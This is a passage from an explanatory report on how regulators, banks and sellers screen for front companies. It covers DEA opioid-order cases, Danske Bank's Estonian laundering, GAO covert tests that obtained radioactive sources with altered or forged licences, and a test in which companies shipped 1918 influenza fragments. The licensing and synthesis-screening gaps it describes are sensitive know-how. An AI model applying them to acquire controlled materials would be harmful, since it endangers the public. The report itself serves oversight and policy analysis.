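The legal dispute was over how much suspicion obliged a company to report an order. An administrative judge largely sided with Masters, reasoning that it had to report a held order only if its staff found diversion likely. By that standard, it had failed only once. The DEA's acting administrator overruled her, reasoning that slight evidence can justify suspicion and that an order of unusual size is suspicious until someone explains it. He revoked the company's registration in 2015, and the appeals court upheld his decision. Masters' compliance chief had testified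 that staff investigated every held order, but the company's files did not support this.

Wholesalers had a fair complaint that the rule was unclear. According to the FDA Law Blog, which takes the industry's side, the DEA had explained what it wanted mainly through conference talks, settlements and individual decisions. Hull (2018), in *DEA Administrative Decisions*, wrote that companies still found the reporting duty unclear after the ruling, though he had helped write Masters' brief and was not neutral. An unclear rule could excuse a wholesaler for misjudging which orders to report, but not for deleting orders its own system had stopped.

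### What the DEA could see

Manufacturers and distributors report their opioid shipments to ARCOS, a national DEA database. In 2016 the Charleston Gazette-Mail used DEA shipment data to show that wholesalers had sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That was roughly 30 pills per resident per day. In 2019, after newspapers went to court, a federal judge released the national figures for 2006 to 2012, which covered about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills.

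Large shipments alone do not prove diversion, because pharmacies serve people from other towns and American doctors were prescribing opioids very freely in those years. But a total as large as Kermit's needs an explanation, and the wholesalers who kept supplying the pharmacy could see, even without the national database, that their own shipments to it were large.

In principle, the DEA had information from every supplier, but in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency's central database of suspicious-order reports covered only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Other companies had been sending their reports to local field offices. Even a wholesaler that reported properly therefore could not be sure that the DEA would connect its report with one from another wholesaler nearby.

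This makes it hard to blame only one side. The files show that people at Masters looked at a warning and got rid of it. Some warnings at the DEA probably never reached anyone who could have recognized the pattern, although the shipment totals had been in the agency's database for years.

### Newer rules in America and Europe

Congress addressed part of this in 2018 by writing the definition of a suspicious order into law and requiring the DEA to run one central database for the reports. It also told the agency to show wholesalers how much other distributors were selling to a pharmacy, without naming those distributors. That last change helps most against a front that spreads its orders among several distributors, but it does not ensure that anyone follows up when an order looks wrong.

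The European Commission proposed a duty to report suspicious sales of explosives precursors in September 2010, too late to affect Breivik's purchases. The first regulation followed in 2013. A later Commission report, summarized by the European Parliament, recommended extending the regulation to professional users and sharing reports that might matter in another country. The present rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021.

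The regulation keeps the most dangerous precursors from the general public, except those with a licence where a member state offers one. Businesses and farmers can still buy them. The seller must ask for proof of identity, the company's name and address, its line of business and the intended use, but need not ask again within a year if the new order is similar to earlier ones. The seller must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who is vague about the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or refuses to prove who they are.

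Breivik Geofarm could have answered most of those questions, because it had a registered trade, a farm and a believable reason to want fertilizer. The duty to report might have done more, but only if the seller had found a first order from a new vegetable grower strange enough to report and someone had then visited the farm. The 24-hour limit applies to the seller, but the delay in Norway was at PST, which took almost five months to assign the list that customs had passed on within weeks of starting the project.

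Drug precursors have separate European rules, which the European Commission evaluated between 2017 and 2019. One question was whether suspicious transactions in unlisted chemicals needed further action, since listing a chemical gives traffickers a reason to switch to an unlisted one. The European Union's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019), which covers explosives precursors, set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for an evaluation. The number of reports that sellers file is a poor measure of success, because a nervous seller may report dozens of legitimate customers. Better measures would be how many reports the police followed up, how long they took, and how often they found someone they did not already know about.

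## Banks that watch accounts after opening them, 1990s to today

Banks report suspicious customers on a far larger scale than chemical sellers do. Congress authorized the reports in 1992, and since 1996 American banks have sent them to FinCEN on a standard form. A bank sees every payment on an account and knows who paid the customer and whom the customer paid, but it often doesn't know where the money came from before that or where it went next.

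### From a payment to a report

The oldest monitoring method is a rule with a threshold. In 2008, for example, Estonia's financial intelligence unit told banks to look for single large payments that did not fit a customer's normal turnover. The guidance appears in Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), a law firm's account of the scandal described below. Rules are easy to explain to a regulator, but they also flag honest customers who have an unusual month.

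Peer-group comparison measures a customer against similar ones. A simple version is:

score = (customer's monthly turnover − peer average) ÷ peer standard deviation

If a bank's café customers take in 40,000 euros a month on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000, a café that takes in 90,000 scores 5 because it is five standard deviations above the average. It may be laundering money, or it may have more customers because it is next to a railway station.

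Network analysis searches all the accounts at once for shared details and for customers who pay each other. It can pick out a group of companies under common control even when each account looks ordinary.

Any of these methods can produce an alert, which goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer compares the payments with the customer's file, may ask the customer for an explanation, and either closes the alert or passes it on for a longer investigation. If the suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious activity report, normally within 30 days in the United States. The bank can rarely show that anyone committed a crime, and it doesn't have to in order to file.

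### Reports filed and reports used

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About half came from banks and credit unions, which filed 2.193 million in calendar 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Other filers include money transmitters, casinos and brokers.

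FinCEN's review gives no rate of false alerts. The most useful count is old and comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks. It surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, so roughly 96 percent of alerts led to no report. That is only an approximate false-alert rate, because reviewers sometimes dismiss a real launderer or report an honest customer.

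The number of reports the authorities use is even harder to determine. Among the banks in that survey that kept count, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about 4 percent of its reports. The industry has an interest in a low figure, and an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that about 10 percent of European reports led to further investigation.

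American agencies publish a different statistic, the share of their cases that involve bank reports. In fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent of the investigations opened by the tax agency's criminal division began with a filing from a bank or another firm, and nine in ten of those filings were suspicious activity reports. The FBI counted the reports that named people it was investigating in five of its programmes. The counts add up to about 20,000, or 0.4 percent of the year's total. The share of useful reports must be higher, since 464 agencies can search the database and a report may become useful years later, but nobody has published that figure.

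### Why most alerts are wrong

A good detector still produces mostly false alerts when fronts are rare. Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts and 100 of them belong to fronts. Its detector catches 90 percent of the fronts and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest customers:

true alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

share of alerts that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4 percent

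The false alerts come from the large number of honest customers. If only ten of the 100,000 accounts were fronts, less than half a percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

The bank can do much better by acting only when two detectors agree. If the second is as accurate as the first and independent of it, it will also flag 81 of the 90 fronts but only about 40 of the 1,998 honest customers. Two alerts in three are then right, but the bank misses 19 fronts instead of 10.

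The improvement depends on the signals being independent. An account that sends money out as soon as it arrives also keeps its balance near zero, so these two signals reflect the same behaviour, and an honest payment agent will show both. The last row of the table assumes that half of the honest customers flagged by the first detector also set off the second.

| What the bank requires | True alerts | False alerts | Share right | Fronts missed |
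|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | 10 |
| Two independent signals | 81 | 40 | 67% | 19 |
| Two overlapping signals | 81 | 999 | 8% | 19 |

A second signal is therefore worth most when it comes from a different source, such as a company register or another bank.

### What machine learning has added

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with a model that learns from past cases. In *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning* (2020), Jullum, Løland and colleagues tested this on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. They trained a model on ordinary transactions, alerts that staff had investigated and dropped, and cases the bank had reported. It ranked transactions better than the bank's existing system. But the model learned to predict what DNB would report, so it could also have learned to miss whatever DNB's staff had always missed.

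Simulated data avoids that problem because the researchers know who the launderers are. Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023) built such data sets in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*. The models they tested did much worse when laundering made up a smaller share of transactions, as the base-rate arithmetic would predict. But simulated data includes only the laundering methods its programmers thought of.

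The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, used simulated payments in its Project Aurora (2023) to test what banks would gain by pooling information. Network analysis of the pooled data detected up to three times as many laundering schemes as banks found alone, with up to 80 percent fewer false alerts. In practice, banks share far less information. More than 7,200 American institutions have registered to exchange information about suspected launderers, but only about 1.4 percent of the reports filed in fiscal 2025 mentioned such an exchange, according to FinCEN.

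In 2023 Google, the vendor, said its system had helped HSBC find two to four times as much suspicious activity with 60 percent fewer alerts. This is the most impressive result from a working bank, but neither company published enough for outsiders to check it. None of these evaluations measured what share of a real bank's launderers the model caught, because no bank knows how many launderers it has.

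### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, bought Finland's Sampo Bank in 2007. The purchase included an Estonian bank that had served customers from Russia and other former Soviet states since the 1990s. Between 2007 and 2015 Danske's Estonian branch had about 10,000 of these non-resident customers, and roughly €200 billion flowed through their accounts. In 2013 these customers generated 99 percent of the branch's profit before credit losses.

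These figures come from Bruun & Hjejle, the firm Danske hired to investigate. It also advised the bank on other matters and did not present its inquiry as fully independent. The US Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted when it pleaded guilty, is harsher about the bank's managers.

Many of the customers were British partnerships with no visible business. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, traced 36 of the branch's corporate customers to a private house in Leicester. The woman who lived there was a house cleaner and knew nothing about the companies. British registration made a shell company look respectable. The branch often had no record of the beneficial owner, and one employee told auditors this was because naming the owners could cause trouble for clients if the Russian authorities asked for information.

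Some of the bankers helped the fronts. According to the Justice Department, employees set up shell companies for customers in return for a "consulting fee". A former account manager who oversaw 300 accounts said his bonus depended only on how many transactions went through them.

Danske had planned to move its Estonian branch onto its central computer system, which would have let staff in Copenhagen monitor the payments, but it dropped the plan in 2008 because of the cost. The branch had no automated monitoring, so account managers checked their own customers' payments by hand. Auditors later concluded that each manager had too many customers to do this effectively. Over nine years the branch filed suspicious activity reports on 653 of the 10,000 customers, while the Estonian authorities made inquiries about 1,007 of them.

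Bruun & Hjejle's investigators later examined the 6,200 customers with the most warning signs and cleared only a few. About 3,500 were suspicious mainly because they shared addresses or other details with many other customers. Another 1,700 had payments that did not match the revenue in their public accounts. The investigators used a low standard, calling a customer suspicious if they could not disprove a suspicion, and they had better software than the branch ever had. But the branch already held the addresses, and anyone could look up the public accounts.

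Suspicious customers were common at the branch, so the base-rate problem doesn't excuse it. If all 6,200 suspicious customers were fronts and the other 3,800 customers were honest, the detector in the earlier example would have raised 5,580 true alerts and 76 false ones. Peer-group comparison might still have failed, because a shell company looks normal among thousands of other shell companies.

### Warnings from outside the branch

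In 2007 Russia's central bank warned Danske about transactions of "doubtful origin" worth billions of roubles a month, and the Estonian regulator criticized the checks at the bank's Estonian branch. Denmark's regulator, the FSA, asked the bank for an explanation. According to the FSA, Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor both replied that there were no problems. The Estonian regulator inspected the branch again in 2009 and was less critical. In November 2012 Danske's internal auditors gave the branch's money-laundering controls the best of four ratings. Employees of the branch did nearly all the early audit work.

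The branch also needed correspondent banks, which are larger banks that hold accounts for foreign banks and process their dollar payments. In December 2011 one American correspondent asked about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with parties under US sanctions. An account manager in Estonia named the owner but said he had nothing to add about related companies, although the owner had three other companies with accounts at the branch. When the correspondent refused to process any more of the shell company's payments, the manager replied that its account had been closed. The owner kept banking through the other three companies. After its staff learned of such cases, the correspondent began to require written confirmation that the owner had also left the branch.

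In 2013 the correspondent bank decided to stop serving the branch, but it let Danske close the account voluntarily to preserve its relationship with the rest of Danske. Danske moved the business to another American bank and said it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer providers, without mentioning the first bank's concerns.

Automated alerts did not always help the correspondents either. ICIJ reports that Deutsche Bank's system flagged a British shell company called Ergoinvest 12 times between July 2013 and January 2015. Staff reviewed the payments each time but filed no report. Deutsche had helped process $2.6 billion for Ergoinvest over three years, while the company declared no more than $35,000 a year in its public accounts. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that Deutsche's chief regulatory officer argued in the Danske case that a correspondent has a secondary role and less need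 to know who is behind the payments. Although a correspondent does not know the customer, Deutsche needed only a public register to compare Ergoinvest's payments with the company's accounts.

### What the whistleblower saw

Howard Wilkinson, who ran the bank's Baltic trading unit, did make that comparison. In 2012 a young colleague asked him to help find information about Lantana Trade, a British partnership with an account at the branch. The British company register showed it as dormant, yet large sums were moving through its account. Colleagues told Wilkinson it was an innocent mistake. At Christmas 2013 he looked up the corrected accounts and found they were false too, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Howard Stephen Jeremy Wilkinson*.

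On 27 December 2013 he emailed managers in Copenhagen under the heading "Whistleblowing disclosure – knowingly dealing with criminals in Estonia Branch". He later found 15 more customers with false accounts. Danske sent auditors from outside the branch, and in early 2014 they took only a few days to confirm that some customers were shell companies with false or missing information in their files.

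Danske then took two years to close the business. In February 2014 it stopped accepting most new offshore customers. In April an outside consultancy listed 17 weaknesses, all critical or significant. In May the bank hired a firm to investigate possible wrongdoing at the branch but cancelled the contract after two executives objected, partly because they feared more "drama". In June the chief executive warned the board that leaving too quickly could lower the price if the bank sold its Baltic business.

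The branch reviewed its own customers that year and dropped 853 of them, or 23 percent. The Estonian regulator inspected the branch in the summer and found that its monitoring effectively did not work. The branch fully accepted one of the regulator's observations and rejected 28. It did not begin a proper shutdown until the second half of 2015, under pressure from the regulator and after losing its remaining dollar correspondent bank. The last accounts closed in early 2016.

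These customers moved about $40 billion more through the United States from 2014 to 2016, after Wilkinson's first email. According to the Justice Department, Danske did not disclose the allegations to any authority until the Danish regulator asked for information at the end of 2017. Bruun & Hjejle found an email mentioning an informal call to the Estonian regulator in 2014, but no other sign of a report.

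Finantsinspektsioon, the Estonian regulator, claimed vindication in *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018). The claim is fair for its 2014 inspection but less so for the years after 2009, when the portfolio kept growing. Danske pleaded guilty in December 2022 to conspiring to defraud American banks and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, part of which the Justice Department offset against other settlements. Its probation ended three years later, according to Bloomberg's *Danske Bank Says DoJ Probation Over Estonia Scandal Has Ended* (2025).

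### Tips compared with audits

Tips like Wilkinson's are also a common way to uncover ordinary workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases investigated by the association's members. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases, and a typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was discovered, according to the summary in Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*.

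In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips uncovered more than three times as many cases as any other method, with internal audit next at 14 percent. The share for tips was the same in the previous edition. The categories overlap in practice. Danske's case would count as a tip, but auditors had to confirm it, and the same audit department had approved the branch's controls a few months earlier. Audits seem to work much better when somebody has told the auditors where to look.

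Occupational fraud, in which employees steal from or cheat their own employer, is an imperfect comparison. The employer is the victim and wants to know about the fraud, and honest colleagues work close to the thief. A front may have no honest employees. Its bank loses nothing from the laundering and may earn fees from it, so a tip from inside the bank can be unwelcome, as it was in Tallinn. The survey also covers only frauds that somebody found and an examiner investigated.

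In the 2026 survey, 88 percent of the fraudsters who went through a background check before they were hired showed no warning signs, according to ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026). A clean check is therefore weak reassurance, but checks may still be useful, because employers turned away an unknown number of other applicants, who could not appear in the survey.

### Is the system worth its cost?

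Critics of anti-money-laundering rules compare what banks spend with what the authorities recover. ICIJ cites a survey for the Bank Policy Institute which found that 14 of the world's largest banks spent $2.6 billion on compliance in 2018. It also quotes a compliance executive's estimate that producing a suspicious activity report costs $10,000 on average. That estimate is probably too high, because $2.6 billion would then pay for only 260,000 reports, and the institute's survey of 19 banks counted 640,000 the year before.

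Ronald Pol (2020) estimated in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* that the rules intercept less than 0.1 percent of criminal money and cost businesses more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. The total amount of criminal money is largely guesswork. A United Nations estimate that launderers move 2.7 percent of world output each year uses data from 2009. Even if the true total were a tenth of what Pol assumed, the rules would still intercept less than 1 percent of it.

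The penalties also encourage banks to report too much, because a bank can pay a huge fine for missing a launderer but seldom suffers for filing a useless report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this incentive in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) and showed that when fines are too high, banks report so many customers that the authorities can no longer tell from the reports whom to investigate.

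Defenders answer that recovered money is the wrong measure. Guy Ficco, head of the US tax agency's criminal division, calls bank filings "essential puzzle pieces" in building cases, in Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Reports can also reveal more when analysed together. FinCEN analysed reports filed from early 2024 to mid-2025 and identified about $9 billion in suspected Iranian shadow-banking flows, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. A count of recovered money would not include that finding, or the crimes people abandoned because they couldn't bank the proceeds.

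The evidence for this reply is mixed. The tax agency found a filing linked to the main subject in 88.6 percent of the cases it opened, but those filings include routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000, and firms file more than 21 million of those a year. A better measure of what investigators would otherwise have missed is the share of cases that began with a filing, which was 11.7 percent. Reports seem to help with cases more often than they start them.

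Deterrence is plausible, but nobody has measured it well. According to ICIJ, launderers took up British partnerships in the early 2000s because stricter American rules and bank policies had made other shell companies harder to use. The rules clearly affected them, but many responded by changing their paperwork. Overall, the system appears to make laundering more expensive and leave investigators a useful archive, while stopping little of the money. Whether that justifies the cost depends mostly on how much crime it deters.

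### Closing accounts to avoid trouble

The published costs also leave out honest customers who lose their accounts. Some lose them to de-risking, in which a bank refuses or drops a whole class of customers instead of judging each one. This can be a rational response to false alerts. If a small money-transfer firm earns the bank a few thousand dollars a year and sets off an alert every month, reviewing the alerts may cost more than that, even if every one is false.

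In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms in Britain that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest carrier of money from Somalis abroad to their families in Somalia, which had almost no ordinary banks. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order to keep its account. GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report and estimated that 80 percent had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some of those closures will have been justified, but GAO's figure doesn't separate them out. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) named profitability as the main reason for de-risking, so fear of regulators is only part of the explanation.

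An honest customer whose account is closed has little chance to appeal. American law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, so the customer may never learn what looked wrong. De-risking can also make fronts harder to find, because customers who lose their accounts may turn to cash or to a bank that asks fewer questions. FATF has told banks since 2014 to judge such customers case by case, but that takes staff time that banks save by closing the account.

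## Covert tests of licensing, 2006 to 2024

GAO investigators tested controls on radioactive materials three times between 2006 and 2022, using fronts they had invented. GAO therefore knew how many fronts there were to catch, which the banks did not. The investigators disguised the fronts differently each time, so the rounds are not strictly comparable, but they are the nearest thing to a repeated experiment on one set of controls.

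Hospitals, builders and oil companies use radioactive sources. NRC licenses the buyers in some American states, while the other states, called agreement states, issue their own licences. An international scale ranks quantities of radioactive material from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. Material in categories 1 to 3 can permanently injure a person who handles it carelessly. GAO was mainly worried about a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

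### A licence by post

In autumn 2006 GAO investigators set up two companies without offices, one in an agreement state and one in a state where NRC issued the licences. In February 2007 they posted almost identical applications to the two regulators, GAO told a Senate subcommittee that July.

An NRC examiner telephoned nine days later to discuss some deficiencies. As a standard security precaution, the examiner asked the company to certify that it would return its machines to the office between construction jobs. The company had no office or jobs, but the investigators faxed the certification. The process took four weeks. NRC had recently finalized 12 screening criteria, which included searching for the company online, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip them.

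The state's examiner called ten days after the investigators had mailed the other application. She also found gaps in it, and said she would inspect the office and the storage area before granting a licence. The investigators had neither, so they withdrew the application. The state's examiners had long visited every new applicant, though NRC's guidance at the time did not require it.

The investigators then altered the NRC licence so that it appeared to allow much larger purchases, and sent it to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell. One offered twice as many machines as the investigators had asked for, with a volume discount. A representative of one supplier said his company did not check licences with NRC. When GAO disclosed the test, NRC suspended its licensing programme until it could decide what to fix.

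### Three empty units

By 2015 the NRC had told regulators to visit every applicant they did not know, so GAO rented an empty unit for each of its three new companies. Only one of the companies got a licence.

The two regulators that refused asked for things a working company would have had. One wanted a copy of the company's state business licence. The other, according to GAO, noticed that the drawings in the application did not match the building, and asked how staff would move the source to their truck when the unit had no garage door. Dale Patrick, who managed North Dakota's radiation programme, told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, that the kind of truck the company needed could not have got into the building. An official with some knowledge of the trade could notice that without a database.

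The newsroom also reported that Texas had issued the licence and that NRC's own regional staff had blocked the application in Michigan. These outcomes did not match NRC's earlier reviews. Texas had satisfactory marks in every area, while North Dakota had recently been under "heightened oversight" because of problems with its licensing staff. Texas also used the longest and most detailed application form of the three.

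In Texas one inspector could visit a company, assess it and hand over the licence without consulting anyone. A state spokeswoman said he had not questioned the company's absence from the Texas business register, which was the easiest thing to check. Texas later fired two managers, reprimanded two members of its licensing staff and made supervisors review every licence.

### Forged licences

In the third round, which began in 2020, GAO did not apply to any regulator for a licence. Its five shell companies had websites and counterfeit licences but no premises, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO said in 2007 that a simple web search would have raised serious doubts about its earlier company, but a search would have been less useful against these five because they had websites.

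Two American vendors each sold the investigators a category 3 source. Earlier rounds had ended when a vendor agreed to sell, but this time the investigators paid and the vendors shipped the sources. An investigator inspected each package on arrival and refused delivery, so the source never left the control of the vendor or the shipper. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) includes photographs of the boxes.

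GAO also tried to buy from foreign vendors to test whether US customs officers would recognize a forged licence. One vendor was ready to sell but first contacted the state that had supposedly issued the licence. The state realized that the licence was fraudulent and called the FBI, which contacted GAO. No American rule required the vendor to check the licence, and it lost a sale by doing so. GAO abandoned the customs test, partly because other foreign sellers did not use the shipper GAO had vetted.

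### Visits, questions and phone calls

| Round | What the company had | Who decided | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A registration and a postal address | NRC | Reviewed the application by post and telephone | Licence |
| 2007 | A registration and a postal address | An agreement state | Announced a visit | GAO withdrew |
| 2015 | An empty unit | NRC's regional office | Visited, and checked business and staff history | No licence |
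| 2015 | An empty unit | North Dakota | Visited, and asked to see the equipment in place | No licence |
| 2015 | An empty unit | Texas | Visited, and accepted promises | Licence |
| 2020–22 | A website and a forged licence | Two American vendors | Accepted a copy of the licence | Sale |
| 2020–22 | A website and a forged licence | A foreign vendor | Asked the state named on the licence | Forgery discovered |

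The prospect of a site visit was enough to stop a company with no premises. A visit stopped a company with an empty unit only when the official insisted on seeing equipment and checking what people said about themselves.

Confirming a licence with its issuer takes a phone call and little judgement. Over the three rounds, six sellers who were ready to deal received an altered or forged licence. Five accepted it, and the only one GAO describes as having asked the issuer discovered the fraud. A pass rate can't be calculated from these cases because GAO does not report how many other sellers turned its companies away. A phone call also doesn't help when the issuer itself has been deceived. If a vendor had called Texas in September 2015 about the licence the inspector had handed over, Texas would have truthfully said it was valid.

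### How permitted purchases add up

A buyer can also make several purchases that are each allowed but together come to a forbidden amount. This is the aggregation gap. The international categories depend on a ratio:

ratio = amount of material ÷ smallest amount that can cause permanent injury

A ratio from 1 up to 10 is category 3, and from 10 up to 1,000 is category 2. If a company buys a source with a ratio of 9 from each of two sellers, each sale is category 3, but the company's total is 18, which is category 2. A company with a category 2 total must have extra protection, including round-the-clock surveillance. GAO's 2015 company got commitments for a category 2 total in this way, without applying for a category 2 licence.

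NRC has largely closed the gap for the two most dangerous categories. Sellers must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an online system, which also compares the buyer's recorded stock with the licence limit. Sellers of Category 3 material can rely on a copy of the licence, under rules last updated in 1978, and the national tracking system does not cover their sales.

Making those sellers call the regulator would expose an altered licence, but it would not stop a company with a genuine licence for one source from ordering from two sellers. Each seller would correctly be told that the licence was genuine. Stopping the second sale requires knowing about the first, so GAO recommended tracking as well as confirmation. Pharmacies exploited the same gap by splitting their opioid orders among wholesalers.

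### Seventeen years of tied votes

After the first test, NRC staff proposed tracking category 3 sources. They estimated the cost at $11 million to $14 million over ten years, shared among the federal government, the states and the licensees. A trade association for sellers replied that the supposed benefits did not justify the expense. Regulators in 24 states also objected, partly because the system for tracking more dangerous material was working badly at the time. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki thought on-site inspections would be enough to stop thefts and diversion. In June 2009 the commissioners split two to two, so the proposal failed.

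The Texas visit made it harder to rely on inspections alone. NRC's account of the second round says the agency responded by retraining staff and reminding regulators not to presume that applicants were acting in good faith. In 2019 NRC made visits to unknown applicants compulsory and added questions about security. GAO counts the recommendation behind these 2019 changes as implemented.

NRC agreed in 2022 that sellers should have to confirm category 3 licences, but it refused to order this immediately. NRC and GAO disagreed about how much harm a category 3 source could do. NRC considered deaths and injuries from radiation soon after an attack, which a category 3 source would be unlikely to cause. GAO also considered cleanup costs and the deaths that an evacuation could cause. It pointed to a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, where less than a category 3 quantity of radioactive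 material led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs.

NRC replied that GAO had looked at the consequences of an attack without considering how likely one was. The criticism is fair, because a covert test can show that a front could buy a source but not that anyone is trying to. A real attacker might also prefer theft. In April 2019 a technician in Arizona stole three radioactive devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, meant to release the material at a shopping mall. But the measure in dispute was a phone call, which could be worth making even if attacks are very unlikely.

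In March 2024 the commissioners again split two to two, this time on the confirmation rule. NRC formally dropped the rule the next month in a Federal Register notice (2024). According to GAO, NRC had taken no further action by March 2026 and had postponed work on making licences harder to forge, which it now expects to finish in early 2027. In June GAO reminded NRC's chairman in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) that the risk from altered and forged licences remained.

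Other rules may become looser. A presidential order of May 2025 required NRC to issue final revisions of all its regulations by 23 November 2026. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes to end the weekly check that category 2 material is still in place, and the reinvestigation every ten years of people with unescorted access to the two most dangerous categories. NRC argues that no reinvestigation since 2013 has led a licensee to revoke anyone's access. Ending these checks would make little difference to a front, because a front with a license would carry them out itself.

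A second proposal, which NRC (2026) made in May, would let users of portable gauges and some other devices register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the rules, instead of applying for an individual licence. GAO's companies appear to have wanted portable gauges in 2007. If NRC adopts the proposal without requiring a site visit, a similar company would no longer face the check that made GAO's investigators withdraw.

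### Weapons parts and DNA

GAO has also tested sellers who had no duty to check their customers. In 2008 and 2009, its investigators used a front company, invented names and rented mailboxes to shop for 12 types of military and dual-use goods inside the United States. They obtained 11, including night-vision equipment and a chip used in guided missiles (Kutz 2009, *Military and Dual-Use Technology*). They passed up the twelfth because it cost more than $7,500, but the distributor confirmed that it would have sold to them. One seller made the front company a certified distributor, with access to unlimited quantities.

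The sales were legal. Export rules applied only when the goods left the country, and a domestic seller had no duty to investigate a buyer unless it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer meant to export them. One manufacturer told GAO it believed its procedures were sufficient because it required new customers to state their name and the end use, but it had accepted a false name without asking anything further. The investigators then mailed harmless copies of some items abroad, and no one stopped them. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Says U.S. Export Control System Needs "Fundamental Reexamination"* reports that Kutz concluded such buyers should be stopped at the sale, because officers were unlikely to detect the goods on their way out.

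Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous virus, as well as who placed it. In October 2023, a group led by Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, tested whether they would notice such an order. With the FBI's approval, the group ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them, as Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee. Only one company recognized a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026). Twelve of the 13 companies in the industry's biosecurity consortium sent the fragments.

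This is much stronger evidence of a failure rate than GAO's handful of licence applications. If the 38 companies were a random sample, a standard 95 percent interval for the share that ship would be 82 to 99 percent. The result applies to screening in October 2023 and to orders that were "lightly disguised", a phrase from the researchers' conclusion as quoted by UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical centre.

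Each company had received an order for a fragment, not for a virus, and could not see what its competitors were selling. No company can close this aggregation gap alone, but the gap doesn't explain why one firm asked for biosafety approval and so many others did not. Some scientists and technology executives, including the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's Sam Altman, have since asked Congress to make screening mandatory, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*.

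### What the testers could not imitate

GAO made only five licence applications in the first two rounds and none in the third. It also tested different regulators and used different disguises from round to round, so the results cannot show whether licensing improved. Researchers can get much larger samples by emailing many sellers at once, as some have done with firms that set up shell companies. The public record of GAO's last round is incomplete because NRC judged some of the information too sensitive to publish.

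The testers did not fear prison either. When the state reported the forged licence, the FBI called GAO and the investigators abandoned the purchase. A criminal might have faced arrest, and that risk may deter some people from trying, so in this respect the tests probably overstate how willing fronts are to take risks.

GAO's investigators were also more restrained than a determined buyer would be. They gave up foreign purchases when they could not be sure of returning the material safely, a concern that a buyer who meant to keep it would not have had.

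## Experiments with shell companies and the spread of ownership registers, 2010 to today

In 2010 and 2011, three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, covertly tested gatekeepers on a much larger scale than GAO had. In the test, called Global Shell Games, they sent 7,146 requests for shell companies to formation firms, which charge between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars to set up a company for someone else. Under FATF's rules, the authorities must be able to trace a company to its beneficial owner, and the formation firm is usually best placed to ask for that person's passport. If it doesn't ask, police who come across the company later may have no way to identify its beneficial owner.

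### Seven thousand emails

The researchers invented 21 consultants who wanted to set up companies for the usual stated reasons of limiting their liability, paying less tax and keeping their affairs private. Each consultant asked formation firms, which set up companies for clients, what a company would cost and which identity documents he would have to send. Many countries do not regulate these firms, so no complete list exists. The researchers searched the web country by country and found 3,773 firms, according to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022). They wrote to each firm twice, at least three months apart.

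Each consultant wrote to randomly assigned firms. Some consultants came from small, rich countries with little corruption. Others came from a corrupt country and worked in government procurement. A third group were citizens of a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Because of the random assignment, a large difference in responses would have to come from the consultants' profiles, not from differences between the firms.

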